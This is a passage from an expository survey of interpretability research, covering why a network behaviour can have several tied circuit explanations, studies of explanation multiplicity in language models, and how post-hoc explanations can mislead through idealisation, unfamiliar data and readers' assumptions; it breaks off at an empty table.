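In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model give one landmark's location instead of another's. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction fits an algorithm that merely returns the source's answer. They would train on many facts and test on others, the same precaution that exposed the overfitted map in the names task.

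## Whether a behaviour has one correct explanation

Even if an algorithm passes every test, with a simple alignment map and names that were not used to fit the map, a different algorithm might pass the same tests, or the same algorithm might pass in another part of the network. Papers often refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour as though there could be only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and gives a counterexample. Two circuits completed sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi perfectly, but shared only 4.1% of their connections.

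### Two ways for explanations to tie

An explanatory task is identifiable if the evidence and the chosen standard determine a single explanation. The term comes from statistics. If data depend only on the sum of two quantities, for example, no amount of that data will reveal either quantity by itself. An interpretability task is identifiable if exactly one of the admissible explanations has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore, such as swapping the labels of two states.

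Two explanations can differ without conflicting. An engineer can correctly describe the same chip in terms of transistors or adders. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* therefore calls two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour by the same standards, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two sources of ties. Underspecification occurs when there is too little evidence to distinguish the admissible explanations, as when "difference" and "peak" tied on the four rows of the nine-number network's table. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several pathways, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own. Méloux and colleagues think underspecification mainly affects probes, feature attribution and sparse autoencoders, while overdetermination mainly affects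 ablation, circuit discovery and interchange interventions.

They recommend restricting which explanations are allowed to reduce underspecification, and asking more questions, usually through interventions, to deal with overdetermination. This division isn't strict, since an extra question also separated "difference" from "peak". The two kinds of tie differ more in what the extra question reveals. It may show that an underspecified explanation was false, whereas in an overdetermined network each tied explanation may describe a real pathway and leave out another.

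### Two pathways that copy the same input

Méloux and colleagues illustrate overdetermination with a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The candidate circuits are the empty circuit, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To test a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to 0 and compare the resulting output with the intact network's.

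When X is 1, {A} outputs 1 although B is 0, and {B} outputs 1 although A is 0. When X is 0, every circuit outputs 0. So {A}, {B} and {A, B} all score perfectly, and only the empty circuit fails.

Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, and it eliminates {A, B}, the only candidate that includes both pathways. Swapping A and B does not change the network, so no preference that treats the two units alike can choose between them.

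Further interventions do break the tie. Each circuit predicts that changing a unit outside it has no effect, which gives the following predictions:

| Test | Network's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. These are interchange interventions, which give a unit the value it would have had with the other input. Méloux and colleagues point out that they knew which interventions to try, and that this is harder to know in a large network, where a pathway may operate only in some contexts.

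The example also shows that a behaviour can have several sufficient circuits and still have one correct explanation. Three circuits can reproduce the output, but the correct explanation of how the network produces it is that the network has two pathways and either is enough.

### Backups that start working after an ablation

Sometimes a second pathway becomes active only because of the experiment. In self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, later components make up for part of what was lost in an ablation, as backup heads do in language models.

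A small change to the previous network produces self-repair. Let A copy X as before, but let B = max(0, X − A), and let the output be A + B. When X is 1, A is also 1, so B is 0 and the output is 1. If researchers set A to 0, B becomes 1 and the output is still 1. The ablation makes A look unnecessary, although A normally produces the entire output. The circuit test is misleading too, since {B} passes it only because removing A activates B.

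Recording the activations helps because B is 0 on every ordinary input. Researchers can also hold B at 0 while they ablate A. The output then falls to 0, which shows A's normal contribution.

Méloux and colleagues count self-repair as overdetermination. Philosophers usually call a case like this pre-emption instead, because the main cause acts first and leaves the backup nothing to do. The distinction affects which explanation is right. An account of how this network normally works should include only A, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour must also disable B.

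Language models seem to have both kinds of redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which, as the model reasoned step by step, several pathways supplied the answer at the same time. Each pathway drew on a different part of the text.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough to search exhaustively, to find out how common ties are. Its main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched in two directions, one starting from circuits and the other from algorithms.

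In the search that started from circuits, they ran each possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate.

The nine-number network, which also computes XOR when its inputs are 0 or 1, is an example. Its hidden unit h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four rows of the network's table. If the cut-off is between 0 and 1, h₁ means "at least one input is on" (OR), and if it is between 1 and 2, h₁ means "both inputs are on" (AND). The other hidden unit, h₂, is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it can only mean AND.

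The search accepts an interpretation only if the earlier gates determine the later ones. An interpretation in which h₁ and h₂ both mean AND fails because both gates are off for inputs of 0 and 0 and for inputs of 1 and 0, but the outputs differ. The only interpretation left is that the output is on when OR is on and AND is off. In the trained XOR network, by contrast, an average of 535.8 interpretations passed for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

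In the search that started from algorithms, the researchers tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR that would fit a network of this depth. They tried assigning each formula's intermediate steps to different groups of units and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula. "Perfect" means that every interchange intervention gave the predicted output, and "minimal" means that redundant versions of the same mapping were not counted.

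Some of these explanations are not rivals in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example, {A} and {B} are incompatible under the paper's definition, even though both pathways exist. Finding two different algorithms is more troubling, unless the network carries out both.

The researchers repeated the search with networks of different sizes, each trained on a single logic gate. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The true number of circuit interpretations is higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

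Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. The number probably fell because a network that has to compute more gates has less unused capacity.

This makes it hard to predict what happens in a language model, which is much larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks. Ties are unusually easy to find for XOR, since it has only four possible inputs. But the researchers also found many valid circuits in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers contained 3,209 of them, and each can be combined with the intact earlier layers to make a circuit for the whole network. The researchers accept that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models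 needs to show why.

### One task, thousands of analyses

Studies of language models in 2026 found many different circuits but disagreed about what the differences mean. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same tools would reach the same conclusion about a model. The answer matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst could submit a contradictory one with equal justification.

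Mahale studied the same names task in GPT-2 small and varied seven analysis choices, such as how to ablate components and how to score a circuit. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most to the task and how widely the computation is spread.

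Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mostly in late layers. Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%.

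The circuits had little in common. Mahale measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The median overlap was 4%, so two circuits with 200 connections each would typically share about 15. This is still far more than chance would produce, so the circuits carry some information about the model.

The circuits also tended to succeed on different examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the analyses were not simply choosing among interchangeable circuits.

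That seems right, but many of these circuits were bad explanations. About a third had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size gave the right answer only about half the time. The study is strong evidence that conclusions depend on the analyst's choices, but weaker evidence that the behaviour has several correct explanations, because a circuit that can't do the task doesn't correctly explain how the model does it. The study also covers only one model and one task.

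### Different circuits that work equally well

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed for each model and varied the words in the input. In their task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should continue with D. They used four sets of words, from rare to common, and a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, 75 circuits in all. The method goes through a model's connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output.

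The circuits seemed specialised for rare or common words. In the largest model, circuits for different sets of words overlapped by only 37% on average. But repeating the extraction with the same set of words changed the circuits almost as much, and only 21–27% of their connections appeared in all three attempts.

These differences had little effect on the circuits' performance. When the researchers added connections found with only one set of words to the connections found in every condition, accuracy on the other sets improved 81–97% as much as on that set. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the extraction method picks from a group of interchangeable circuits.

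They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall memorised pairs after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of individual examples, but this is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it seems. The circuits were right 88–96% of the time on average, and circuits with that accuracy would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the connections the circuits share and on how well they transfer between sets of words.

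The level of detail also affects how different two circuits appear. Many studies keep every connection leaving a selected component, including those the extraction method rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections found in all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Testing circuits this way can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

These results conflict less with Mahale's than they seem to. Mahale's circuits came from different methods and varied widely in size, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues used circuits that mostly performed the task well. Under those conditions, the circuits look like overlapping subsets of one redundant mechanism. Their evidence comes mainly from a simple copying task, although a smaller test with subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

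### Different units that change the same answer

The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 units from a model with 32 billion weights changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how many individual units such a change requires and whether a different group of units could produce it.

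The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Replacing 12 random units never had this effect.

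Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight units, depending on the model and question. Two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 successful cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They occurred in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer had a small lead over the intermediate one, but in 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. To see why we might expect this, suppose that replacing any one of the 12 units reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, replacing any four units eliminates it, and many pairs of four-unit subsets have no units in common. Eliminating a lead of 6.5 takes seven units, and any two groups of seven must share at least two.

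So whether a group of units looks unique depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer. Finding two groups that can each change the answer doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms for producing it. Yavuz calls the result about confidence exploratory because the boundary between small and large leads was chosen after seeing some of the data.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of units can pass the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's lead for the right capital by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The model seems to depend on a signal from these units that stays nearly the same whichever capital the question is about.

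### Whether researchers need a unique explanation

A pragmatist would say researchers don't need a unique explanation as long as the one they have lets them predict and control the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this position reasonable. The position suits cases where the rival explanations give the same answers to every question that matters. In the network with two copying units, {A} correctly predicts every ordinary output.

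Control requires a fuller explanation. Someone who wants to stop that network from outputting 1 and knows only about {A} will ablate A, and the output will not change. If A and B were pathways for a dangerous behaviour in a language model, a developer who disabled only one might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. So whether there are other explanations can matter even to a pragmatist.

Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to report every tied explanation. A researcher who followed this advice with only the original circuit test would report that either pathway suffices. Mahale proposes a version of this advice for regulators, in which analysts list the defensible ways to do an analysis and report how many lead to the same conclusion. In the GPT-2 study, 41.1% of analyses supported the most common conclusion, well below the 80% required by the loosest standard Mahale considered.

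Reporting every interpretation is honest, but nobody can learn much from a list of 45,543, and researchers cannot list them all for a large model. They would have to summarise the interpretations. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that most runs select. This is practical, but it could leave out a real pathway that only a few runs find.

Others would choose between explanations by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another when both fit the evidence. Simplicity is the usual example, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed a set of such criteria for mechanistic interpretability. Virtues are useful for dismissing contrived explanations, such as the algorithm that adds three numbers by first calculating a − 7b, but less useful when the candidates are equally natural. In the XOR experiments, preferring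 circuits with fewer components did not single out one explanation, and the researchers doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Choosing the simplest explanation can also give the wrong answer, as when it eliminates {A, B}.

### Comparing explanations by what would implement them

It may be more useful to ask whether two explanations really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. They call this interpretive equivalence, and it can be approximate.

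h₂ can be described as detecting that both inputs are on or as correcting an overcount. On this definition, the two descriptions count as one interpretation if they place the same requirements on a network. But "OR and not AND" and "either the first input without the second, or the second without the first" are different interpretations of XOR. The nine-number network implements only "OR and not AND", because its hidden activations don't record which input was on.

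Sun and Toneva use this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation, without first working out what it is:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
2. Check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear formula can convert one into the other with little error.
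3. Repeat this many times in both directions, and let f be the proportion of comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as close.
4. Calculate the congruity, 1 − |2f − 1|.

If the two networks have the same interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so f is about 0.5 and the congruity is about 1. If its own variant is always closer, f is 1 and the congruity is 0.

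They first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also seems to reflect how closely related two algorithms are.

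On the names task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between them. The low congruity between families agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two. If the high congruity within families holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one in the same family.

The method addresses ties by comparing whole sets of implementations instead of single circuits. But researchers still have to find a circuit to know which components they can safely change. In the network with two copying units, an analyst who started from {A} would make variants by changing B, and one who started from {B} would change A. The definition also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues' result implies that, if the maps are unrestricted, almost any network implements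 almost any algorithm for the task, so the comparison can't distinguish between algorithms.

### Underdetermination in science

Scientists face a similar problem, which philosophers call underdetermination, when two theories fit the same evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Quine's translator likewise has evidence that fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" as translations of the same word.

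It matters whether the theories fit all possible evidence or only the evidence collected so far. The two descriptions of h₂ fit all possible evidence equally well, but the tie between "difference" and "peak" was temporary. Many of the ties that researchers have found in trained networks could also be temporary, since two explanations that pass one set of tests may not both pass another.

Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to break such ties because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, they have access to the whole system and can intervene on any part of it. A physicist can't set a variable inside a star to a chosen value and run the star again. But the number of possible interventions grows so quickly with a network's size that nobody can try them all in a language model. Sun and Toneva note that even finding the smallest circuit for a task is computationally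 intractable.

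## How much an explanation may leave out

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, and nobody could read a report of all the results, so any usable explanation has to leave things out. The omissions don't necessarily make it false. "The window broke because someone threw a rock at it" is true even though it doesn't mention how thick the glass was. But an explanation with no errors can still imply something false about what it omits, and so lead a reader to a false conclusion.

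### The argument that explanations must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks error is unavoidable when a simpler model explains a complex one. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain a network that is too complicated to understand, researchers build a simpler model that reproduces most of its predictions.
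2. If the simpler model matched the network completely, people could use it instead and wouldn't need the network.
3. They do need the network, so the simpler model must differ from it somewhere.
4. Wherever it differs, it is wrong about the network.
5. Users can't tell whether the explanation in front of them is one of the wrong ones.
6. So they can't trust the explanations, and therefore can't trust the network either.

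If the simpler model agrees with the network 90% of the time, for example, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

The first four steps are right about approximations, such as the decision trees that imitate the small network, but they don't apply to every explanation. For example, "You would have got the loan with $10,000 more in your account" is a claim about one applicant, and the bank can check it by running the network. The fifth step is weaker still. Anyone who has both models' outputs can see whether they agree on a particular case, so the bank could withhold the explanation when they disagree.

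Rudin has a better argument, which is that matching outputs do not show that the two models use the same information. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. The copied inputs x₁ and x₂ are an extreme case, since a model that outputs x₂ always agrees with one that outputs x₁ but gives the wrong reason for every output.

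Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, she would replace the black box with a model people can understand directly. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does, and she finds that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful data. She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in areas like image recognition, though she thinks researchers can make some of them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. But nobody has a short list of rules that does what a language model does, so people who use language models often have to choose between an imperfect explanation and none.

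### When a distortion is harmless

Scientists routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions in a model or theory. Sullivan (2024) asks in *SIDEs* what separates successful idealisations from deceptive ones, and starts with two examples from outside AI.

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T:

PV = nRT

R is a constant. The law assumes that the gas's particles don't interact, which is false. Physicists can correct it by adding terms:

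PV = nRT × (1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …)

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. The extra terms hardly matter in a thin gas, where n/V is small, but they do matter at high pressure, where physicists switch to another law.

In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that deliberately included a false assumption to save computation. It treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and RIVM later removed the assumption. A model of a thin gas can ignore interactions between particles because they barely affect the pressure, but the distance that road pollution travels has a large effect on how much of the pollution comes from roads.

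Sullivan turns this contrast into tests by borrowing a theory from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Let b be the network and e the explanation. She considers three versions:

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: removing any group of features that e treats as irrelevant leaves b's decision unchanged.
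- Probability: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Elimination covers single features as well as groups because the effects of features in a group can cancel out. When the small network's inputs are both 1, setting both to 0 leaves the output unchanged, but setting only one to 0 changes it. So an explanation that treats both inputs as irrelevant because their Shapley values are 0 fails. A race-based model of COMPAS could nearly pass the map test, but it would fail elimination if it treated age and criminal history as irrelevant and COMPAS's scores depended on them.

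Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black-box model it was explaining only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but the attacks by Slack and colleagues suggest that neither method reliably satisfies it. Fleisher takes a more favourable view, arguing that feature-importance methods idealise much as scientists do, by simplifying, flagging the features that make a difference, and focusing on one causal pattern. Sullivan replies that this shows what the methods aim for but doesn't show that they achieve it.

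Her conclusion depends on a working assumption that these methods should meet Strevens's standard. The map test is also stricter than anything physicists demand, because the ideal gas law would fail it. An 85% agreement rate is therefore not a failure in itself. But physicists can rely on the gas law because they know it breaks down at high pressure, whereas the 85% figure doesn't show which cases make up the other 15%.

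### How the purpose changes what may be missing

Whether an omission matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose gender made the largest difference to a loan decision. Advice on how to get the loan next time can leave gender out because the applicant can't act on it, but an explanation of the decision that left it out would hide discrimination. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as the bank doesn't present it as the reason for the decision. The advice also has to account for what else would change in the applicant's life if she followed it. If she can earn more only by changing jobs, and a new job counts against her, "earn more" may be bad advice.

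Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends incomplete explanations for a different purpose, judging whether a decision was justified. A judge might explain a lenient sentence by saying that she believed the offender was remorseful and that she wanted to help him reform. We can assess those reasons without knowing anything about her brain. Zerilli thinks an explanation of an automated decision can often work the same way, if it cites something like beliefs and goals and lets people track the system's behaviour. In his view, it doesn't have to be complete, or even faithful to how the system computes its predictions.

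This depends on what "track" means. A race-based model could track COMPAS's scores in existing records and still give a false reason for them, and the reason matters a great deal to whether a decision was justified. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, changing only a person's recorded race would change the race-based model's prediction but not the COMPAS score. An explanation should track the effects of such changes as well as the existing scores.

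Oh points out in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) that human experts also explain their decisions imperfectly. In some studies, what experts paid attention to often differed from the reasoning they reported. People still rely on experts with good records, and Oh thinks scientists can likewise learn from approximate explanations of networks. Oh's standard is "bounded factivity", or truth within openly acknowledged limits.

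The comparison is a good reason to trust a network with a good record, but not to believe explanations of its decisions. If experts often misreport their reasoning, we should doubt their reports. Oh's better argument is that in scientific practice, an explanation of a diagnostic network may suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which researchers can then check against other evidence. Oh limits this defence to scientific uses of networks trained on labelled examples, and to explanation methods that do better than random scores. Someone denied parole can't run an experiment to correct a bad explanation, so Oh's argument doesn't answer Rudin's argument about high-stakes decisions.

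### One unit with several apparent meanings

An explanation can be accurate for the inputs researchers examined but wrong for others. In a well-known early example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten that most activated a given unit in its last layer.

In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated Unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle or a band signing a contract. In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Someone who had used only one of these collections could have confidently given the unit a label that was useless for the others.

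The researchers then tested how common this was. Two annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences for 25 units and 33 random directions in the layer's activations, and in 29 sets of ten sentences drawn at random. They didn't know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Units | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
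| Random choice | 14% |

Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns just as often as units did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a unit was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose two main causes, besides mistakes by the annotators. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's activations, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one collection to another. Some directions did have a consistent meaning within one collection. For 23–30% of the pairs of words and units tested, depending on the collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the unit's direction. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

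### What automatic labels miss

Labels for sparse autoencoder items rely on the same kind of evidence, and language models often both write and score them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *DECODE* that this process can leave its own mistakes undetected. For example, an item might be active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". These words are all misspelled, and a label about their meanings would miss that pattern.

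Kim and colleagues call this kind of error missed syntax, because the label omits a pattern in the form of the text, such as a shared prefix. They call it missed context when the label omits a shared topic or tone. In both cases the item has a clear pattern, and the error comes from the labelling model. Two other kinds of error come from the autoencoder. An item may be active on passages with nothing in common, or two items may divide one concept arbitrarily, for instance if each is active for half of the terms in mathematics and the halves don't really differ. Checking each item separately won't reveal the arbitrary division, because each looks coherent alone.

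A low score for a label doesn't show which of these went wrong. DECODE therefore compares labels from three language models and scores from three tests, and lets people inspect the passages. People classify a small number of items and a program extends their judgements to the rest. The researchers tried it with three experts on an autoencoder with 16,384 items. Kim and colleagues recognise that agreement between language models is only a rough guide, because the models may share biases. The program can also spread an expert's mistake to many similar items.

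### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A simplified model can also match the original almost perfectly on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small language models trained on balanced brackets, where ([]) is correct and ([)] is not. The training set had 200,000 sequences, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten brackets open at once. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions earlier.

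Each model had two attention layers. The second searched for the most recent unclosed bracket by comparing numbers that described the current position with those for earlier positions. The researchers simplified this step in several ways. One version kept only the few directions in which those numbers varied most across 1,000 training sequences. Another made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention.

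| Test sequences | Original model's accuracy | Version with four directions | Version with a single position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | Perfect | Almost always agrees with the original | Close match |
| New arrangements | Almost perfect | Often disagrees | Close match |
| More brackets open at once | About 75% | Often disagrees | Slightly more accurate than the original |

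Someone who studied the version with four directions would underestimate how well the original handles new arrangements, while someone who studied the version with a single position would overestimate how well the original handles deeper nesting. Neither would have discovered their mistake from the familiar sequences.

Suppose a network outputs a + b, and b is 0 for every training input. A method that keeps only the directions that vary will drop b, and the simplified model will still match the network on those inputs. If a new input makes b equal to 3, the simplified model is wrong by 3. Collecting more training inputs won't expose the error, because b is 0 for all of them.

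The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code and then tested on code with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on using one piece of information precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller when many nearby clues point to the same answer.

### What readers add

Some false conclusions come from the reader. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people a network's prediction about whether a bank would raise someone's credit card limit. The network used six facts about each applicant and was 73% accurate. Participants saw three explanations: SHAP scores, a counterfactual (changes that would alter the outcome), and curves showing how the applicant's score would vary if only one fact changed. For each explanation, the interviewers asked some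 questions it could answer and some it couldn't.

Participants usually read an explanation correctly when it contained the answer. When it didn't, they often constructed an answer from assumptions about how the explanation worked. For example, some judged how important a fact about the applicant was by the shape of its curve. But if the applicant's income is close to average, income can have a SHAP score near 0 even though its curve is steep.

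Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they hide complicated details, some of which people need to interpret the explanations correctly. Giving participants the other explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistakes. The researchers then designed a chatbot that first tells people why the current explanation can't answer their question, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for SHAP scores and for the curves. The nine interviews are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make, but not of how common those mistakes are.

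A clearer explanation can make this worse. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed in a user study that people tend to trust explanations that follow good practice, even when the explanations are deceptive. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception and attributes deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as malice.

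### Plausible or faithful

Asking people whether an explanation makes sense tests only whether it is plausible. To find out whether it is faithful, researchers have to compare the explanation's predictions with what the network does.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, argues that researchers put too much weight on faithfulness. It proposes judging an explanation partly by what people take it to mean and whether they can act on it. It also warns against explanations that are easy to understand but have little to do with what the model did. People need explanations they can use, but usefulness can't make up for unfaithfulness when they are checking the network itself. A convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a review looks fake could persuade a moderator to delete a genuine one.

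How researchers present an explanation can also make it seem more plausible than it should. Rudin gives the example of a picture of a dog for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing because it highlights the dog. Even if the map correctly shows which part of the picture the network used, it leaves out how the network used it. Researchers can expose the problem by also showing the maps for wrong labels.

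### Concepts without a name

A plausible label is especially tempting when a network uses a concept that people have no word for. Suppose an autoencoder feature is active in 1,000 passages, 900 of which are sarcastic, and inactive in another 300 sarcastic passages. "Sarcasm" may be the best available word, but it is wrong about 100 of the passages where the feature is active and 300 where it isn't. Annotators who see only the ten passages that activate the feature most may find no errors in the label.

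Annotators can't easily tell whether the remaining 100 passages are noise or share something with the other 900 that nobody has noticed. Kim and colleagues blame the autoencoder when an item's passages seem to have nothing in common, but an item for an unfamiliar concept could look the same. Researchers could check whether changing the item has a consistent effect on the model's output for new passages, and whether a separately trained autoencoder finds the same item. If both hold, "noise" is probably the wrong description.

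Researchers could give the concept a new name and teach it with examples, as scientists do with unfamiliar phenomena. If people learn to sort new passages correctly, they have acquired the concept even if they can't define it. If people can't learn it, researchers can still describe when the item is active and what it affects. That description might be enough to predict the model's behaviour, but calling the item "sarcasm" would suggest that people understand the concept when they don't.

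### What a statement of scope should include

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides an explanation should say what people may conclude from it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. It tells her to reapply when she has $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and return at 34.

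Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 won't count against her (monotonicity) and that the advice will still be valid if other facts about her, such as her age, change a little (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants similar advice (stability around the input). None of these assumptions follows from the bank's statement. If its model approves people with at least $14,000 only up to the age of 33, the advice is correct today but will be wrong by the time she follows it.

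To check the second assumption, the bank looks for a range for each feature such that the model approves everyone within those ranges. An explanation card puts the result into ordinary language. In an example using a decision tree and German credit data, a refused applicant gets a card with the advice to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice still holds if he saves more, as long as he doesn't open a checking account. His housing doesn't matter, but a change of job could alter the decision. The researchers think such cards could help providers meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act.

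Finding the limits is easy for a small decision tree. For a complicated model, they may be so narrow that the advice is nearly useless, but she would at least learn that from the card. The bank should also say which version of the model the card describes, since it may have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

Other kinds of explanation need different information:

| What goes wrong | What the statement should include |
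|---|---|
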